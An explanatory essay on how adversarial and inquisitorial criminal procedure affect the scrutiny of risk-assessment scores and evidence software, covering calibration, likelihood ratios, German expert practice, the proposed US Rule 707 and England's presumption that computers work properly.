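# How legal tradition shapes oversight of algorithmic tools in criminal courts

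## The two legal traditions and the two kinds of tool

Criminal courts in many countries now receive the output of computer programs. Some programs estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. Others produce evidence about past events, such as how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, how fast a car was going, or what a seized phone contains. Both kinds make mistakes, and a mistake can take away years of someone's liberty. Who can catch it depends partly on how the country runs its criminal cases.

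Lawyers sort most Western legal systems into two families. Common-law systems, such as those of England, Ireland and the United States, descend from English law, and precedent binds later courts. Their criminal trials are usually adversarial, meaning that two opposing parties run them. Civil-law systems, such as those of Germany, France and the Netherlands, descend from the law of continental Europe and rest on codes. Their criminal trials are usually inquisitorial, meaning that the court investigates the facts from an official case file.

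### One defendant, two courtrooms

Suppose a robber threatens a shopkeeper with a knife, drops it and runs. A laboratory finds DNA from several people on the handle, and a program calculates how well the mixture fits the DNA of a man the police have arrested.

In an American court, the police and the prosecutor build the case against the defendant, whose own lawyer builds the defence. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), a book chapter on software as evidence, describes a system in which the parties themselves investigate, find witnesses and choose what to introduce. The defence may call its own DNA analyst to answer the prosecutor's, if it can pay. In *AI in the Courtroom* (2020), the Basel law professor Sabine Gless compared how US federal law and German law treat evidence from software. One weakness she found on the American side is that poor defendants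 struggle to hire respected experts, and judges hesitate to spend public funds on experts when they suspect the defence of distorting the science to create doubt.

Before the jury hears an expert, the judge rules on admissibility, meaning whether the jury may consider the evidence at all. In federal courts the test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The judge asks whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known error rate is and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. If the judge admits the evidence, the defence can cross-examine the analyst, and the jurors then decide how much weight to give it. They return a verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" without giving reasons, so nobody learns whether they trusted the program, misread its number or ignored it.

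An American appeal court looks mainly for legal errors, such as a judge letting in unreliable expert testimony, and overturns a verdict on the facts only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. England's Court of Appeal has a wider test. It quashes a conviction it considers unsafe, and can hear fresh evidence. In both countries, the defence must usually have found the fault in the software first.

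In Germany, a prosecutor would lead the investigation of the same man and have a legal duty to look for exonerating as well as incriminating evidence. The results would go into a case file, which the defence lawyer could read in full by the end of the investigation. The *German Criminal Procedure Code* requires a court to order the DNA test unless the suspect consents in writing, though in urgent cases the prosecutor or the police may order it. The expert must come from outside the investigating authority, or from a unit separate from the investigators, and receives the sample without the person's name, address or date of birth.

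The code gives the judge the power to select experts, guide their work and order a new opinion if the first looks insufficient. The prosecution and the accused can challenge an expert on the same grounds as a judge. In practice, however, the prosecutor typically picks the expert for mechanical tasks, such as reading data out of a machine, during the investigation, and the court accepts the choice, according to Gless. The expert's report therefore shapes the case before the defence has made any argument about it.

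The defence can ask the court for a second expert. The court may refuse if it thinks it already has the necessary knowledge, or if the first opinion has proved the opposite of what the defence alleges. The court cannot refuse on the second ground if the first expert's competence is in doubt, the opinion contains contradictions or relies on wrong facts, or the new expert has better methods. To use these exceptions against a program, the defence has to know something about how it works, but Gless found that German reports on certified measuring devices typically left out the raw data and the details of the design.

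Professional and lay judges then decide the case together, and a guilty verdict needs two-thirds of their votes. Under the principle of free evaluation of evidence, the court weighs all lawful evidence by its own reasoned conviction, and few rules exclude evidence as unreliable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did reject the polygraph in 1998 as "a completely unsuitable means of proof", but a doubtful program generally reaches the judges, who may or may not discount it.

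German criminal courts, unlike American juries, give reasoned judgments. The court must state the facts it finds proved and, as a rule, the other facts from which it inferred them. If nobody appeals, it may write a shorter version. Gless is ambivalent about how much this requirement helps. Judges who write with an appeal in mind may explain their reasoning fully, or they may use stock formulas that survive review but barely address the particular case.

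In Germany, a defendant convicted by a local court can get a full second trial on the facts. But a robbery at knifepoint is tried first in a higher court, the regional court, and its judgments can be appealed only on points of law. The judges on that appeal work largely from the written reasons, which won't show an error in the DNA program that the trial court never noticed.

### How real systems mix these features

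Few countries fit either description. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights surveyed the member states of the Council of Europe and counted fourteen that used only professional judges in criminal cases, twenty-four in which lay and professional judges decided together, and ten with a traditional jury. The ten included Austria, Belgium and Spain, all civil-law countries. Spanish jurors had to give brief reasons, and a defendant could appeal against their verdict. Austrian jurors gave no reasons, and a defendant could only appeal against the sentence or enter a plea of nullity.

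A Belgian jury answered "yes" to four questions, convicting Richard Taxquet of murdering a politician. The Strasbourg court held that he had not had a fair trial because he could not tell why the jury had convicted him. The British government had argued, the Law Gazette reported, that the judge's detailed summing-up of the evidence serves the same purpose as written reasons. The court did not require every jury to write reasons, and it left traditional juries lawful.

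Common-law countries also try many criminal cases without a jury. In England, magistrates try most criminal cases this way. The government had planned to let judges sit alone in more of the serious cases, but the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced in October that the government would drop the plan, except for long and technical fraud cases, which involve many digital records.

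Most cases in both traditions never reach a contested trial. American defendants usually plead guilty in exchange for a lighter outcome. German law allows negotiated agreements on the sentence but not on the verdict, and these agreements normally include a confession. The German court formally keeps its duty to establish the truth, but in practice a confession removes most of the reason to examine how a program reached its result. An American defendant may plead guilty without understanding how strong the machine evidence is.

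For risk scores, the most important mixing of the two traditions happens after conviction. In common-law courts a judge, not a jury, usually sets the sentence, and the evidence rules are looser. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing. The judge reads a report that a probation officer has compiled, often from hearsay, and the defence may dispute its contents. This is much closer to a German judge working from a case file than to a jury trial. American courts are likely to encounter reoffending scores at this stage, where the *Daubert* test, which screens expert evidence before a jury hears it, does not apply.

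### Predicting the future, proving the past

A risk assessment tool is a scoring method that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or miss court. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an American news outlet's explainer written soon after the First Step Act of 2018, describes how developers build one. They start with records of past defendants that include features such as age and number of previous arrests, and a known outcome, often rearrest within two years. They then use a statistical procedure to calculate how much weight to give each feature in predicting that outcome. Officials apply the weights to a new person and usually get a label such as "low" or "high". Some tools use court records alone, and others add an interview.

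Such scores enter a case at bail, sentencing and parole. In Germany the nearest equivalent is an expert opinion on dangerousness. Under the code, the expert should start preparing it during the investigation if preventive detention is likely.

The method has two weaknesses. Rearrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so a tool that predicts it perfectly would still misstate who commits crimes. Tools also come to be used for purposes they were not designed for. COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in the *Loomis* ruling, was first built to help corrections departments manage their cases, but judges later used it in sentencing.

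Evidence software produces output, such as a DNA match statistic or a measured speed, that one side offers as proof of a past fact. It is used earlier than risk assessment, in the investigation and at the trial on guilt. Both kinds include systems with notorious faults. OxRec, a reoffending score that Dutch probation officers used, is a risk assessment tool, and Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office relied on to prosecute its own branch managers, is evidence software.

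The distinction matters because the two kinds of tool fail differently. If a man with a 20 per cent risk score reoffends, that does not prove the score wrong, because one in five people with that score are expected to reoffend. Showing that a risk tool is inaccurate requires the records of many people, which no single defendant has. A speed reading is right or wrong about one car at one moment, and an engineer can test the device on a car whose speed is known. DNA mixture statistics look like speed readings but are harder to check.

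### Three numbers

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a tool gives 200 people a 20 per cent chance of reoffending and about 40 of them reoffend, it is calibrated for that group. If 80 do, the risk it reports to judges is half the actual rate.

A calibrated tool's mistakes can still fall unevenly across groups, which was central to the dispute over COMPAS. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups and rates 50 of the first group and 20 of the second as high risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of the high-risk people and 20 per cent of the low-risk people reoffend, so the labels mean the same thing for everyone. But in the first group, 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend were rated high risk, or 33 per cent, compared with 8 of 72, or 11 per cent, in the second. ProPublica measured errors like these and called COMPAS biased against Black defendants.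 The maker of COMPAS called it fair because people with the same label reoffended at similar rates across groups. An imperfect tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

AUC measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three reoffenders scored 8, 6 and 3, and three non-reoffenders scored 7, 4 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. Doubling every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so a tool can rank people fairly well while badly overstating everyone's risk. A court that hears only the AUC therefore cannot know whether about 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk actually reoffend.

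Evidence software reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For example, if the DNA pattern on a knife has a probability of 0.8 when the defendant contributed to it and 0.0008 when a stranger did instead, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.0008 = 1,000.

The odds that the DNA on the knife is his are the program's ratio of 1,000 multiplied by the odds from all the other evidence. The ratio alone does not make it 1,000 to 1 that he handled the knife. If nothing else singles him out from 10,000 other men in the city, the odds from the other evidence are 1 to 10,000, and the result is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, which is about a 9 per cent chance that the DNA is his. If the program had reported 10,000, the chance would be 50 per cent.

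A tenfold error in a likelihood ratio therefore matters a great deal, and the usual validation studies may miss it. They can show that a program seldom links a non-contributor to a DNA mixture, but not whether it should have reported 100 instead of 1,000. A likelihood ratio depends on modelling assumptions and, as *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* explains, has no true value in the world to compare it with. Checking it means having specialists examine those assumptions and the code, which is slow work.

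### What counts as oversight

In nearly every court system a human signs the decision, but meaningful human oversight also requires review by a person who has the information, competence, authority and time to reject a tool's output, and who sometimes does.

A reviewer without information sees only the label. This shows when a judgment repeats "high risk" without mentioning what went into the score or how often people with that label reoffend. Some vendors make this hard to avoid by keeping their weights secret.

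A reviewer's lack of competence is harder to spot, because the reviewer may feel quite sure. The American federal pretrial tool sorts people into five levels. The Appeal reported that fewer than 20 per cent of people in level five face a new charge while on release, but a judge could easily suppose that the level means an 80 to 100 per cent chance of trouble. German judges have a similar problem when they decide that they can answer a scientific question without an expert, which Gless calls an often unrealistic self-assessment.

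Authority is missing when the person who sees the mistake cannot act on it. A probation officer might note that a score looks absurd but still have to enter it. An appeal court might suspect that a program's output is wrong but have no power to reopen the facts.

When courts lack time, hearings last a few minutes, judgments repeat identical paragraphs, and judges rely on the same trusted expert every time. A German reform commission recorded in 2015 that judges defended their repeated use of experts who could deliver at short notice. The Crown Court in England and Wales had a backlog of nearly 81,000 cases in 2026, which leaves little time to examine source code.

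The last part of the definition, that the reviewer sometimes rejects the output, does not by itself show that the reviewer is catching errors. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who accepts everything misses all 100 errors. One who rejects 100 outputs at random catches about 10 errors and discards about 90 correct results. A rejection rate near zero is a warning sign, but a high rate proves little until someone checks which outputs the reviewer rejected.

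The two traditions also distribute these conditions differently. In an American trial, a defence expert may have the competence and the judge has the authority to exclude evidence, but the jurors, who make the final decision, know only what the parties chose to tell them. In Germany, the bench holds most of the authority and can order more time, but it relies on its expert for the other conditions.

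### What the evidence can show

Scholars have studied these questions using several methods, which provide different kinds of evidence. Comparative theory gives reasons why a jury or a case file should matter but does not measure whether it does. Written rules establish what a court must do, but a duty to give reasons shows little about whether those reasons engage with the tool. Rulings show how judges dealt with challenges that somebody had the knowledge and money to bring, so they omit the faults that nobody noticed. Histories of software errors are the best source on who finds faults, but they cover only faults that came to light, and the famous ones are probably not typical. Field studies record what judges did with real scores. It is hard to tell from them what the same judges would have done without the scores, because places that adopt a tool often change their bail or sentencing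 law at the same time. Experiments solve that problem by varying the advice at random, but they use invented cases in which nobody goes to prison. Surveys record what judges say about their own habits. Countries also differ in legal aid, caseload and the tools they buy, so a difference between an American finding and a German one does not by itself show that legal tradition produced it.

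## What comparative legal theory predicts

Several scholars have tried to explain how legal tradition might affect whether courts catch a program's mistakes. They argued from rules and institutions, without measurements, but their arguments are specific enough to yield four predictions that can be tested against rulings, error histories and field studies.

### How officials are organised

The Yale law professor Mirjan Damaška gave the best-known explanation of why the two traditions prove facts so differently. In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), he described two idealised ways of organising officials. In a hierarchical system, career officials work in ranks, and superiors routinely review their subordinates' decisions. In a coordinate system, officials of roughly equal standing share authority. Many are amateurs who serve briefly, and their decisions are usually final.

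Much of procedure follows from how a legal system organizes authority. Superiors need a record of proceedings they did not attend, so a hierarchical system keeps a case file, gathers proof in stages and expects lower officials to explain their decisions in writing. Jurors serve only until the verdict, so a coordinate system concentrates the proof in one continuous hearing with live witnesses and leaves the preparation to the parties.

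The same logic explains the rules on admissibility. An American judge can keep doubtful evidence from the jury, but German judges decide the facts themselves, so they would have to disregard evidence they had seen and then excluded. Gless agrees with Damaška that this, together with the unhurried, piecemeal pace of continental proceedings, is probably the main reason those proceedings have so few clear rules of evidence.

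Software output suits a case file because it arrives early and in writing, and an expert can spend weeks studying it. But later readers of the file see only what someone chose to include. A jury trial is a poor setting for examining a program in detail, though it gives the opposing party a reason to look beyond the official record.

Damaška was explaining why procedures look as they do and did not claim that either model finds more errors. He also thought the common-law model was weakening. In *Evidence Law Adrift* (1997), he argued that common-law rules of evidence depend on the jury, the concentrated trial and the parties' control of proof, and that all three were in decline.

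### A source that nobody can cross-examine

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the American evidence scholar Andrea Roth examined accusations whose source is a machine. She distinguished tools that help people convey information from machines that convey a message of their own. A telephone transmits a caller's words, whereas a DNA program produces its own assessment of how strongly a sample points to someone.

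Common-law courts distrust statements by people who are absent from court, because those people may have lied, misremembered or seen poorly and cannot be questioned. The hearsay rule therefore generally excludes such statements. By definition it covers only statements by people, so machine output usually falls outside it. Under US federal law, the *Daubert* test may not apply either if the prosecution presents the output without a human expert.

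Cross-examining a programmer does little to test a machine's result. The programmer can explain in broad terms how the software works, but *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* points out that the result in a given case comes from the machine's operation, not from the programmer's thoughts. A modern car also has several driving assistants, each with its own code and training data, so the defence would have to question many people.

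The same chapter argues that American law relies too heavily on cross-examination and a high standard of proof at trial. American law already makes an exception for eyewitnesses who identified a suspect under suggestive conditions. A judge must first decide whether the identification is reliable enough to admit, because such witnesses are usually sincere and questioning rarely exposes their mistakes. Software deserves similar treatment, and it is easier to test than a memory because the same program runs in many cases.

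Roth's remedy is to move the confrontation out of the courtroom. Before trial, both sides would get access to the code and training data and could experiment with the machine. An expert who took part would then report to the court.

One objection is that human minds are black boxes too, since a witness cannot show how her brain recognised a face. But she can answer a question that nobody prepared, such as whether the street light was on. A program can be tested this way only if someone reruns it with changed inputs, which Roth wants the defence to be able to do. Roth's argument therefore undermines the case for questioning in court, but not the case for letting a hostile party do the testing.

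Software evidence complicates the contrast between the traditions. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the US Supreme Court read the right to confront witnesses as a rejection of the old continental practice of convicting people on written statements. Justice Goodwin Liu of California's Supreme Court warned in a 2012 dissent that courts might "gradually recreate through machines instead of magistrates the civil law mode" of gathering evidence. In Damaška's terms, a software report in a jury trial is like a page from the official case file, but without the superior officials who are supposed to check it.

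### From sensor reading to opinion

How serious this is depends on the kind of data the machine produces. Gless's *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2026) sorts machine output into three kinds. Raw data are unprocessed recordings of physical quantities, such as distance or temperature. An algorithm computes measurement data from raw data, and a court can follow the computation if someone discloses the algorithm. Evaluative data are assessments that an AI system produces on its own, and nobody can fully reconstruct them.

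A car produces all three. Suppose a sensor counts 15 wheel turns per second, which is raw data. If the wheel has a circumference of 2 metres, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, which is measurement data. An expert who has the count and the formula can redo the calculation. If the owner had fitted smaller wheels with a circumference of 1.9 metres, the true speed was about 103 kilometres per hour.

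The car's drowsiness alert is evaluative. EU rules began requiring such warnings in new cars in 2022. Gless, Lederer and Weigend (2024) explain in *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* that sensors follow the car's position in its lane and the driver's steering, posture and eyelid movements. A trained model continuously evaluates these signals. When the result crosses a threshold the programmer set, the car warns the driver and records the warning.

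Now suppose the car crashes and a prosecutor offers the alert as proof that the driver was too tired to drive. An expert who wants to retrace it runs into several obstacles:

- The car does not store everything the model used. The lane markings, the road surface and the light at that moment may be gone.
- Even with every input and the full source code, the expert may be unable to say why the trained model treated this combination of signals as drowsiness.
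- If the system adapts itself while driving, the version that issued the alert may no longer exist.

The reasons for doubt are ordinary. A manufacturer worried about liability may set the system to warn at the first sign of tiredness. A model trained only on athletic white men might misread an Asian woman's posture and eye shape.

If the alert is meant to prove that the driver received a warning and drove on, the court needs only an accurate log, but if it is meant to prove that he was drowsy, the model's judgment must be right.

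Engineers can test a system's accuracy over many cases even when nobody can reconstruct how it reached a particular assessment. Suppose that, in a simulator, a drowsiness detector alerts for 800 of 1,000 drowsy drivers and 40 of 1,000 rested ones. An alert is then 20 times as probable if the driver is drowsy, a likelihood ratio of 20. But if, among drivers whose eyelids naturally sit low, it alerts for 800 in 1,000 drowsy drivers and 400 in 1,000 rested ones, the ratio for that group is only 2. A court that relied on the first figure would overstate the evidence against such a driver tenfold. The two legal traditions make different people responsible for asking whether a trait like this affects the system's accuracy.

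### What an opponent would find

An adversarial trial gives the defence a strong motive to find a fault that helps the accused. A laboratory can stop testing once it has confirmed that its software works, but a defence expert has reason to keep looking. The first prediction is therefore that adversarial trials will expose errors when the defence can inspect the tool and pay a competent expert to do so. Otherwise, they should expose few.

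Gless shows that American defendants often lack one or the other. Prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused, but only if the government has it. The code and training data of a car's drowsiness system belong to the manufacturer, which may claim trade secrecy. Even for forensic tools, some courts have refused to let the defence see the laboratory's underlying notes. A defendant can subpoena documents from a company, but the judge decides whether public funds will cover the cost.

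These conditions make the prediction hard to refute, because a failure to find flaws at trial can always be blamed on poor access. The prediction is best tested in cases where the defence had both the code and the money to examine it. If its experts still found only what the developers had already reported, that would seriously weaken the main argument for party-run testing. Those cases should also show how often paid experts raised doubts about sound programs, since partisan motives encourage that too.

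### What an official expert would find

Gless thinks continental procedure is in some ways better suited to testing complex systems, which takes time, repeated runs and a detailed record. A court-appointed expert can do this outside the courtroom, obtain data with the help of the prosecutor or the judges, and put the results in a file that both sides read. In an American trial, a written record of such tests would meet objections unless the expert came to court to be questioned.

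In their 2024 article, Gless and colleagues want American courts to borrow from this approach. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 already lets judges appoint their own experts, but judges rarely do. The article recommends revising the rule so that, when technical evidence is in doubt, the judge calls and questions a neutral expert first. The parties would then question that expert and call their own.

It also proposes a new Rule 403A, which would require the judge to exclude data from a technological source whose reliability and accuracy "cannot reasonably be determined". This second proposal differs from German practice, since German courts rarely exclude evidence as unreliable.

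The financial argument for borrowing Germany's system of court-appointed experts is strong. The state initially pays the court's expert. A convicted defendant is liable for the fee, but the state usually ends up paying it if he is poor and in prison. A defendant who wants his own expert has to pay in advance, so the German system helps poor defendants only through the court's expert.

The argument about accuracy is weaker. Gless and colleagues say they know of no data showing that German practice handles such evidence better. They also suggest that judges and jurors find partisan experts less credible. If so, a neutral expert's mistakes will do more damage, because judges and jurors are more likely to believe them.

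An official expert also tends to answer the question the court asks. For a certified speed camera, the court usually asks whether the police used the device correctly, so the answer doesn't reveal a fault in its design. Gless describes a life cycle in which courts first consider a kind of evidence too new to trust, then test it, then accept it as generally reliable, and finally trust it blindly. German judges are more likely to allow a second expert on a new technique than on a familiar one. An error missed in the early years therefore becomes harder to challenge as courts convict more people on the flawed evidence.

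This leads to the second prediction, that judges in court-run trials will catch the faults that official experts look for and otherwise defer to the tool. They should usually find a missed calibration or an operator's mistake but miss errors in the code. The prediction would be wrong if court-appointed experts regularly examined the software without a request from the defence.

Court-run systems could still do as well or better overall under this prediction. An official test protects every defendant, including the majority who never hire anyone. If the authorities check for the right faults before they approve a device, the courts may have fewer errors to find.

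### What written reasons would show

Gless and colleagues describe the German duty to give written reasons as an effective check. An appeal court will reverse a judgment that contradicts itself or does not adequately explain its findings. They argue that a court which simply believed a drowsiness alert would violate the duty to give a rational explanation, because it could not say why the alert was correct.

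But German judges may rely on an expert's findings that they cannot verify, provided that the relevant scientists generally accept the expert's methods. A judgment that uses a stock formula calling the expert qualified and the method recognised may therefore survive an appeal without explaining how the program works. Gless and colleagues also expect judges who have a duty to find the truth to face considerable pressure to accept a device's assessment, because rejecting it might mean losing important information.

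The third prediction is only that written reasons and appeals on the facts let a second judge, a journalist or a researcher see that a tool played a part in a decision. They do not ensure that anyone notices a mistake. The prediction fails if judgments leave out scores that the judges had in front of them, or mention them too vaguely for a reader to tell what they contributed.

An appeal on the facts lets a second court examine the tool afresh, but the court gains little if it reads the same report by the same expert. In theory, this retrial has an advantage only when it brings in something new, such as raw data or a different expert. The same is true of English appeals that hear fresh evidence.

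### The case against tradition

The fourth prediction, which competes with the others, is that legal tradition has little effect on a court's chance of catching an error. That chance would depend mainly on the money available for testing, who owns the tool and who uses it.

Gless's 2026 introduction to a set of country reports on AI evidence from different legal families offers some support for this. Across the volume, courts generally tended to admit such evidence without much scrutiny of its validity. Gless had observed in 2020 that most American courts hesitate to examine technology that the public considers safe. England, where the parties run the trial, has long presumed that computers work properly unless someone shows otherwise. If courts in both traditions defer to technology in this way, legal tradition cannot explain the deference.

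Ownership affects oversight in a similar way everywhere. A company that refuses to reveal its code hinders both court-appointed and defence experts, although the court may have stronger powers to compel disclosure. Gless notes that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, does not settle how a defendant could overcome a claim of business secrecy. A public laboratory's tool that outsiders can inspect should be easier to challenge in any country.

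The type of user matters because police analysts, probation officers, judges and jurors differ in training and in what they can do about a suspicious result. In these respects, a probation officer in Utrecht may have more in common with one in Wisconsin than with a Dutch judge.

The drowsiness example comes from a Swiss case. In 2016, Swiss media reported that a politician's car had repeatedly warned him of errors linked to fatigue before a crash that injured a 17-year-old. Officials in Switzerland's civil-law system have a duty to find the truth. But the politician accepted a penalty order, a punishment that the prosecutor's office sets and that becomes final unless the accused objects within ten days. As a result, no trial court examined the alert, and none would have after an American plea bargain.

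A related objection is that the traditions have converged. The European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to question the witnesses against them, and the European Court of Human Rights includes experts among those witnesses. The Court also requires equality of arms, meaning that the defence can present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the prosecution. Gless describes how German appeal courts began to use these ideas to give drivers the raw data behind speed readings. She argues in her 2026 chapter that the defence should also be able to run its own searches with the tool the prosecution used, such as Hansken, the Dutch search engine for seized data. American scholars such as Roth want more testing before trial, which is closer to continental practice.

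Convergence in formal rules can be misleading, though. The German code provides for a form of cross-examination, but Gless reports that lawyers make no meaningful use of it. American judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. Each system has had a version of the other's main safeguard in its rules for decades and has largely ignored it. This suggests tradition works through professional habit as much as through rules, and it is evidence against the claim that the differences between the systems have disappeared.

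Testing whether legal tradition matters requires comparisons that hold other factors constant, such as defendants' funds and the tool's vendor. If tradition matters little, courts in different traditions should treat the same commercial tool in much the same way when defendants have similar funds, and courts within a single country should treat an open public tool very differently from a secret commercial one. If tradition does matter, differences between countries should remain even when the funding and the vendor are the same.

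## What the written rules require

Court rules on software determine who must ask whether a program works, and when. In the United States and England, a judge or defendant usually raises the question about one piece of evidence in one trial. French, Italian and EU law mostly set out in advance what courts and public authorities may do with software in all cases. This difference roughly follows the divide between common law and civil law, with some large exceptions.

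### The American judge as gatekeeper

In 1923 James Frye appealed his murder conviction to a court in Washington because the trial judge had refused to let his lawyers show the jury the result of a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The appeal court sided with the judge. *Frye v. United States* gave American courts their first widely used test for scientific evidence, which requires a method to have gained "general acceptance" in its field before a jury hears about it. A judge can apply the test without understanding the method, by finding out what specialists think of it.

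Much then depends on which specialists the judge listens to, and *Frye* gives little guidance on that choice. Forensic analysts who use a DNA mixture program every day may accept it almost unanimously, while software engineers might first want to know who has tested the code.

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and in *Daubert* the Supreme Court held that they had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. General acceptance, which *Frye* had required, became one factor among several. New York, Illinois and California still use versions of *Frye*, so American courts can apply different tests to the same program.

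Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four conditions for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. A judge who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a DNA program is reliable on mixtures from four people must therefore exclude the result. Before the change, many judges admitted doubtful evidence of this kind and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

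The most developed American safeguards against bad science are in the evidence rules, which do not apply at sentencing. They therefore cover evidence software but not most uses of risk assessment tools.

### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 also has a gap at trial because it governs witness testimony. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how a party can avoid the rule. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. If an expert uses an AI system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the opinion. But it may not apply if a police officer runs a face through a recognition program and tells the jury that it found a match, even though the officer may have no idea how the program works. A party can also submit the output with a written certificate and call no witness.

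Other rules cover such output but set a lower standard, authenticity, which means that an item is what the party says it is. A certificate can establish that a printout came from a certain program without showing that the program's answers are right.

In 2025 the committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. Its first version required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if that rule would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting.

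The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. They pulled in different directions:

- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
- The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, shared the rule's aims but argued that its text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.
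- The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied to those who wanted to wait that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.
- Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted a duty to warn the other side, and some wanted to require an expert every time.

The foundation's worry has some merit. A rule that explains how to offer AI output without an expert can look like permission to do it, and a lawyer with a weak expert might decide not to call the expert.

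In May 2026 the committee reviewed a redraft that met several of these objections. It covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Under the redraft, the party offering the output must give the other side reasonable notice and must ordinarily supply an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances.

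The explanatory note to the redraft is more useful to a defence lawyer than the rule itself. It lists matters that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
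- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works.

These points would have changed the argument over the car's drowsiness alert, because a judge would have had to ask whether the detector had been tested on drivers with naturally low eyelids. Under the note, judges should usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but the party offering the output can overcome this with an expert's account of the training and evidence of a low error rate. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

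Even so, the redraft would affect fewer criminal cases than the debate suggests. A DNA analyst normally testifies in person, so Rule 702 already applies to the program she used. A defendant who pleads guilty usually gives up the hearing at which a judge would apply the new rule. Access to the system is also only one factor for the judge, and the draft provides no money for a defence expert to examine it.

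The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. It wanted technologists and lawyers to examine the text at its autumn meeting and advise on whether the rule was needed. It told its parent committee, which met in early June, that it recommended no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

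In the same autumn discussion, the committee considered a separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a defendant who alleged that a recording was fake would have to produce some evidence of fabrication before the prosecutor had to show that it was probably genuine. The committee saw little urgency, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

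The committee scheduled a symposium on both drafts for October 2026, but neither has become a rule. The Law360 article *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a stalled effort and protests from lawyers and judges. Federal judges still have no rule specifically for AI output offered without an expert witness.

### England's presumption that computers work

England has repealed its special rule for computer evidence, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had either worked properly at all material times or had no fault that affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarised these conditions in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

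The section was less demanding in practice than it looks, because a person in a responsible position could certify that the machine had been working. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills because she knew how they worked in daily use. Few people in her position, however, could say whether an accounting program sometimes lost a transaction.

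The Law Commission, the official body that proposes changes to English law, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought the section addressed the wrong problem, since most computer errors came from people typing in wrong data, and made prosecutors prove something nobody seriously disputed. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

Courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable. But defendants may not have access to the evidence they need. If a shop's accounts show £10,000 missing, the manager accused of taking it can say that the program must be wrong, but the error logs that would support her belong to the shop or its supplier. She needs the logs to challenge the presumption, and a court may want some sign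 of a fault before ordering their disclosure. The Post Office's Horizon prosecutions made this weakness in English evidence law widely known.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament repealed the matching civil provision in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. A person accused of theft based on a computer record therefore starts with an express presumption against her, which a person sued for the same money does not face.

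From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on software in criminal proceedings. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated. Both treat the computer as a keeper of records, whereas police and prosecutors now use programs whose outputs are uncertain. A face-matching system can work as its makers intended and still identify the wrong person, and a test of whether it was "operating properly" would miss the error.

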